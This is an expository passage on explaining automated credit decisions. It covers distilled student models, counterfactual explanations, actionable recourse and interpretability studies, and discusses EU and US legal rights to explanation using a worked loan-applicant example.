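Raising the income to 40 does not change the decision. Raising it to 42 would have, and so would paying off 8 of the debt, although the student's rule wrongly implies that this repayment would not help. Running both models on the original application would not have revealed the error, because both reject it.

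The student's fidelity score would not have revealed it either. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 20 and 80 and debts between 0 and 40, independently. The network approves applicants with debt D if their income is at least 30 + D/2, while the student approves anyone with an income of at least 40. The two thresholds are 5 apart on average and incomes span 60, so the models disagree on 5/60 of applicants and fidelity is about 92%. But raising income to 40 is not enough to get the network's approval for anyone with debts above 20, and these people make up 57% of the applicants whom both models refuse. Fidelity is high partly because it counts many applicants with incomes so high that any sensible rule would approve them. People who follow the student's advice end up at its threshold, where it is most likely to disagree with the network.

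The student's advice overstates how much more people with small debts need to earn. An applicant with an income of 31 and debts of 4 needs to earn only 1 more, but the student's rule sets the increase at 9.

The lender can prevent the first kind of failure with one query, by running the altered application through the network before recommending the change. The lender has to search the network itself to find changes that work.

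### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change, such as "if your income had been 42, you would have received the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these explanations to people affected by automated decisions to help them understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in future.

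If x is the applicant's data, f the network's score and y′ the score needed for approval, their method looks for the altered data x′ that minimizes

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the required score, and the second penalizes moving far from the original application. The program starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to y′. The distance is

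d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of variable k, is the typical distance between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it puts income, debt and years of employment on a common scale.

Suppose the median absolute deviation is 10 for income and 8 for debt. Raising the applicant's income by 4 then has a distance of 0.4, and reducing the debt by 8 has a distance of 1, so the method selects the income change. The best income is 41 when λ is 0.05, 41.9 when λ is 0.5, and 41.99 when λ is 5. The search approaches 42 from below, and the network would still refuse an applicant who earned 41.99, so the lender has to round up and check the result.

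Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most variables unchanged. Each point of score adds 0.1 to the distance if it is gained through income and 0.25 if it is gained through debt, so changing income alone keeps the distance smallest. An explanation that mentions one or two changes is easier to use than one that adjusts twenty variables slightly.

Unlike a student model, a counterfactual found this way is exactly right about the network at the point it describes, provided someone has checked it with a query. It also doesn't require a simple model of the whole network. But it covers very little. The applicant learns that an income of 42 would have been enough with debts of 24, but not what income would be enough with debts of 30.

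A single counterfactual can also leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Suppose the lender's record of the debt is wrong and the true figure is 14. The correct score would be 31, and the applicant should have the loan. An applicant told only about income would have no reason to check the debt figure, but one told "with debts of 16 or less, you would have received the loan" would. Wachter and her co-authors suggested providing several different counterfactuals, which makes it more likely that one is useful.

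Some counterfactuals are useful only for contesting a decision. In one of Wachter and colleagues' tests, a network predicted law students' grades, and for some students the closest counterfactual changed their race as well as their test score. Nobody can change their race, but the counterfactual is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on it.

The closest input may not describe a possible loan applicant, so the program needs rules about which combinations of values are realistic. The same kind of search can produce *adversarial examples*, which are tiny, meaningless changes that flip a network's answer, such as a few altered pixels in a picture.

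*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that most research still considers only the closest input with a different outcome. It separates *sufficient* reasons from *necessary* ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason. A change is sufficient if it is enough to alter the decision, and necessary if the decision can't change without it. For the applicant with debts of 24, a raise to 42 is sufficient but not necessary, because reducing the debt also works. For an applicant with no debts and an income of 28, earning more is necessary. It would help both applicants to know whether earning more is their only option.

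### Changes that a person can make

*Recourse* is a change that the affected person can make to reverse the decision. A counterfactual may not offer recourse. For example, "if you were ten years older" can correctly describe what would change the network's decision, but the applicant can't act on it.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu, in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), built this requirement into the search. For a person with data x, they look for the action a that minimizes

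cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to that person. It can hold some variables fixed, such as age, and let others change only in one direction or within limits. The models are linear, meaning they add up weighted variables and compare the total with a threshold. For such models, a standard optimization program can find the easiest action or prove that none exists.

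Suppose the applicant can earn at most 1 more and pay off at most 6 of the debt. The raise adds 1 to the score and the repayment adds 3. Neither is enough alone, but together they bring the score from 26 to exactly 30. If the applicant could pay off only 5, the best possible score would be 29.5, and the applicant would have no recourse.

Ustun and colleagues proved two results that show how much recourse depends on A(x). The first is that everyone has recourse if at least one variable with a nonzero weight can change without limit. If the total falls short of the threshold by s and the variable's weight is w, any change of more than s/w in the right direction is enough. In the loan example, a shortfall of 4 and an income weight of 1 give the required raise of 4. The guarantee is weak in practice because nobody can raise their income without limit.

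The second result is that one unchangeable variable can remove recourse completely. Suppose a scorecard gives one point for each of three things that applicants can change, takes away two points for a past bankruptcy, and requires three points for approval. Someone with a bankruptcy can score at most one point, so no change they make would get them approved, even though the scorecard is easy to read. Before using a model, a lender can check for this by counting how many of the people the model would refuse have no recourse.

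Checking whether any action would change the decision is harder for a deep network than for a linear model. If a search finds no such action, it may have missed one. A linear student trained to imitate the network would make it possible to prove that no action works on the student, but that proof might not hold for the network.

### What the advice takes for granted

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines explanations that single out a few variables, including counterfactuals and the "principal reasons" that American lenders have long had to give. Such explanations work with models of any complexity and don't require a company to disclose its model. But their usefulness depends on several assumptions that are easy to overlook. The table illustrates these assumptions using the loan applicant.

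| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A change in a variable corresponds to a real action | The applicant raises their income by changing employers, which resets "years in current job" to zero |
| The training data alone can put variables on a common scale | Other people's debts vary widely, so the method treats paying off 8 as a small change, although this applicant has no savings |
| The variables matter only to this decision | Paying off the debt uses up money that the applicant needs for rent |
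| The model stays the same | The lender raises the required score to 32 before the applicant, now earning 42, applies again |
| More of a good thing never hurts | The applicant finds a job that pays 55, and the network treats the sudden rise as a sign of fraud |
| There are only two outcomes | A score of exactly 30 gets a loan, but at the highest interest rate |

The second assumption directly affects the distance measure of Wachter and colleagues. If the median absolute deviation of debt were 40 instead of 8, reducing the debt by 8 would have a distance of 0.2, less than the 0.4 for the raise. The recommendation for the same applicant would then change from the raise to the debt reduction.

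Better data can repair some of these failures, but Barocas and his co-authors find that the repairs create new problems. One is a paradox about autonomy. Counterfactuals are supposed to let applicants choose what to do, but the lender has to learn or guess about their savings, health and family to offer choices that suit them.

Another problem is that the lender can choose which explanation to give. Income of 42 and debt of 16 are both true answers, but if the lender earns interest on the existing debt, it has a reason to mention only income. Requiring several counterfactuals reduces this freedom but does not remove it.

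More useful explanations also make it harder to keep a model secret. In the loan example, the two counterfactuals lie on the network's boundary, one at an income of 42 with debts of 24 and the other at an income of 38 with debts of 16. Anyone who assumes that the boundary is a straight line can work out from these points that 8 of debt counts as much as 4 of income, and so recover the whole rule. A real network would take many more points, but people who pool their explanations can use them to train a student of the lender's model.

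Even reliable advice may not improve the outcome that the network predicts. The applicant could get the loan by borrowing 8 from a relative to pay off the recorded debt, yet be no more likely to repay the loan. The diabetes model that treated nail fungus as a sign of low risk is a clearer example. "If you had nail fungus, your predicted risk would be low" would be a correct counterfactual for some patients, but getting nail fungus would not protect anyone from diabetes.

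A change that alters the network's decision can get an applicant a loan without making repayment more likely. An applicant who wants to avoid default, or a lender that wants its advice to produce reliable borrowers, needs a change that improves the chance of repayment. A student model and a counterfactual describe only the network, so neither can identify such a change without evidence about causes. The lender could look for that evidence by following applicants who took its advice and comparing their repayments with those of similar borrowers.

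### What people do with simple models

This advice assumes that people can use it. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared four ways of presenting a classifier: decision tables, decision trees, and two kinds of rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. Participants answered questions that required applying or interpreting the models. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and most preferred them. In every format, participants gave worse answers when the models were larger.

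The differences between formats matter for distillation because the same rule can often be presented in any of them. A lender that has extracted a small tree can print it as a table without changing its predictions. A refused applicant mostly needs to calculate the effect of one change, and participants in Tan and colleagues' bicycle study did this kind of calculation better with a very small tree than with curves.

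*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers can't measure interpretability directly. They can only vary features of a model, such as its size, and measure how this affects what people can do with it. The study measured how well people predict the model's output, how closely they follow it, and whether they notice its mistakes.

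In their experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two variables or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its inputs and output. The versions gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

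People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely than other participants. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded people and distracted them from the odd combination.

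Guessing a model's output is close to what an applicant does when planning a change, so the result supports giving applicants very short models. Contesting a decision requires noticing that the model has made a mistake, and seeing the rule made participants worse at this. The comparison is imperfect because an applicant studying their own refusal has more reason to look for errors than someone pricing a stranger's apartment. The participants also saw the model's real weights, whereas people who read a distilled rule must guess where it differs from the network. The experiments did not test how well people do that.

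### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that contradicted the refusal by showing very good credit standing. The only explanation it gave was that certain data about her had received equal weight. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of other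 scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information.

The Court of Justice held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The right's main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company must still explain its system even if the system is complex.

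For a credit profile like this one, the Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court left that decision to the Austrian court, but the explanation must also enable people to understand which of their personal data the company used. An explanation that mentions only income would probably fail that test if the network also used debt.

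The judgment does not discuss distilled models, but its wording is a problem for them because it requires the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". In the loan example, "approve if income is at least 40" is concise and intelligible, but the network never applied it. A lender that gave this rule as an explanation would risk repeating Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of supplying information that did not match the real assessment.

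Companies also cannot withhold all explanation by claiming a trade secret. If they believe the information contains one, they have to give it to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases.

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives its current text. The right covers decisions that an organization bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The systems are those listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical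 infrastructure, and they include most credit scoring of individuals. Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But amendments adopted in summer 2026 postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. A Council of the European Union document on the proposed amendments explains that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. On that reading, Article 86 already applies, but people cannot use it before December 2027 because it covers no decisions until then.

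Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the Act generally does not cover high-risk systems introduced before the classification rules apply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that already uses a network and does not significantly change its design could therefore stay outside Article 86 even after those rules start to apply. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

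The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's reasoning about the GDPR also applies to Article 86. It wants official guidelines under which organizations would explain decisions without being asked and justify any refusal within a short deadline. It also argues that an explanation should let people recognize violations of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight or poor data. This is a consumer group's position, not settled law. If courts or regulators adopt it, a counterfactual alone will not be enough, because "with an income of 42, you would have received the loan" does not show whether a person supervised the system.

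### American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send a notice that states the specific principal reasons or explains how to request them. The notice does not have to say what the applicant would need to change. "You did not reach the required score" is too vague, but "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" can be acceptable, although it does not tell the applicant what income would have been sufficient.

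A distilled model can give the wrong reasons for a decision. The network in the loan example uses both income and debt, and the applicant could have gotten the loan by changing either. A lender that took its reasons from the distilled model would list only income.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if they use complex algorithms, and may not use an algorithm that prevents them from doing so. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. A 2023 circular added that lenders cannot tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form if it does not reflect the real reason.

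Neither the 2022 circular nor the 2023 one is in force as guidance. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that the regulator was withdrawing many guidance documents. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one.

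The withdrawal removed the regulator's stated view of how the duty to give specific reasons applies to opaque models. It left the duty itself in place, because it did not repeal the act or Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports consumers' lawyers, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC, 2025). Judges can find the reasoning persuasive, but a lender can now reply that the regulator no longer endorses it.

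### Letting the readable model decide

Applicants can get better advice from distillation than from a counterfactual if the lender replaces the network with the student. The rule "approve if income is at least 40" was bad advice only because the network still made the decision. If the lender adopts the rule, an applicant who reaches 40 gets the loan.

That particular rule ignores debt, so it may be a poor judge of who will repay. A short scorecard can do better:

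- Add 1 point for every full 2,000 of income.
- Subtract 1 point for every full 4,000 of debt.
- Approve at 15 points or more.

The applicant with an income of 38,000 and debts of 24,000 has 19 − 6 = 13 points and needs two more. Raising the income to 42,000 or reducing the debts to 16,000 would provide them. The applicant can also see a third option that neither counterfactual included, which is to earn 40,000 and reduce the debts to 20,000, for 20 − 5 = 15 points.

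The scorecard does not match the network exactly because it counts only full steps. Someone with an income of 39,000 and debts of 19,000 scores 19 − 4 = 15 and gets the loan, but the network's score of 29.5 would have meant a refusal. The scorecard would give this applicant false hope if the network still made the decision, but the mismatch can't mislead anyone about the decision once the scorecard makes it.

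A published scorecard also solves some of the problems that Barocas and his co-authors identified. The lender cannot choose which changes to reveal, because applicants can see all of them. It does not need to know about an applicant's savings or family, because the applicant can pick the most suitable change. People can check their points before they apply, and someone with a wrong entry in their record can see whether correcting it would matter. A three-line scorecard would probably be easier to defend under the Court of Justice's standard than a complex formula, because it is short and is the procedure the lender applies.

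The lender can still change the scorecard next year, and an applicant can gain points in ways that do not make repayment more likely. Publishing the rule makes such gains easier, which is a real reason for lenders to keep their rules secret. A readable rule also does not guarantee recourse, as the scorecard with the bankruptcy penalty shows.

If the scorecard predicts repayment much less accurately than the network, the lender has good reason to keep the network and use it to search for changes that would get an applicant approved, checking each change with a query before suggesting it. The lender can still publish the student as a rough guide to how the network behaves, but it should not tell applicants that meeting the student's rule will get them a loan.
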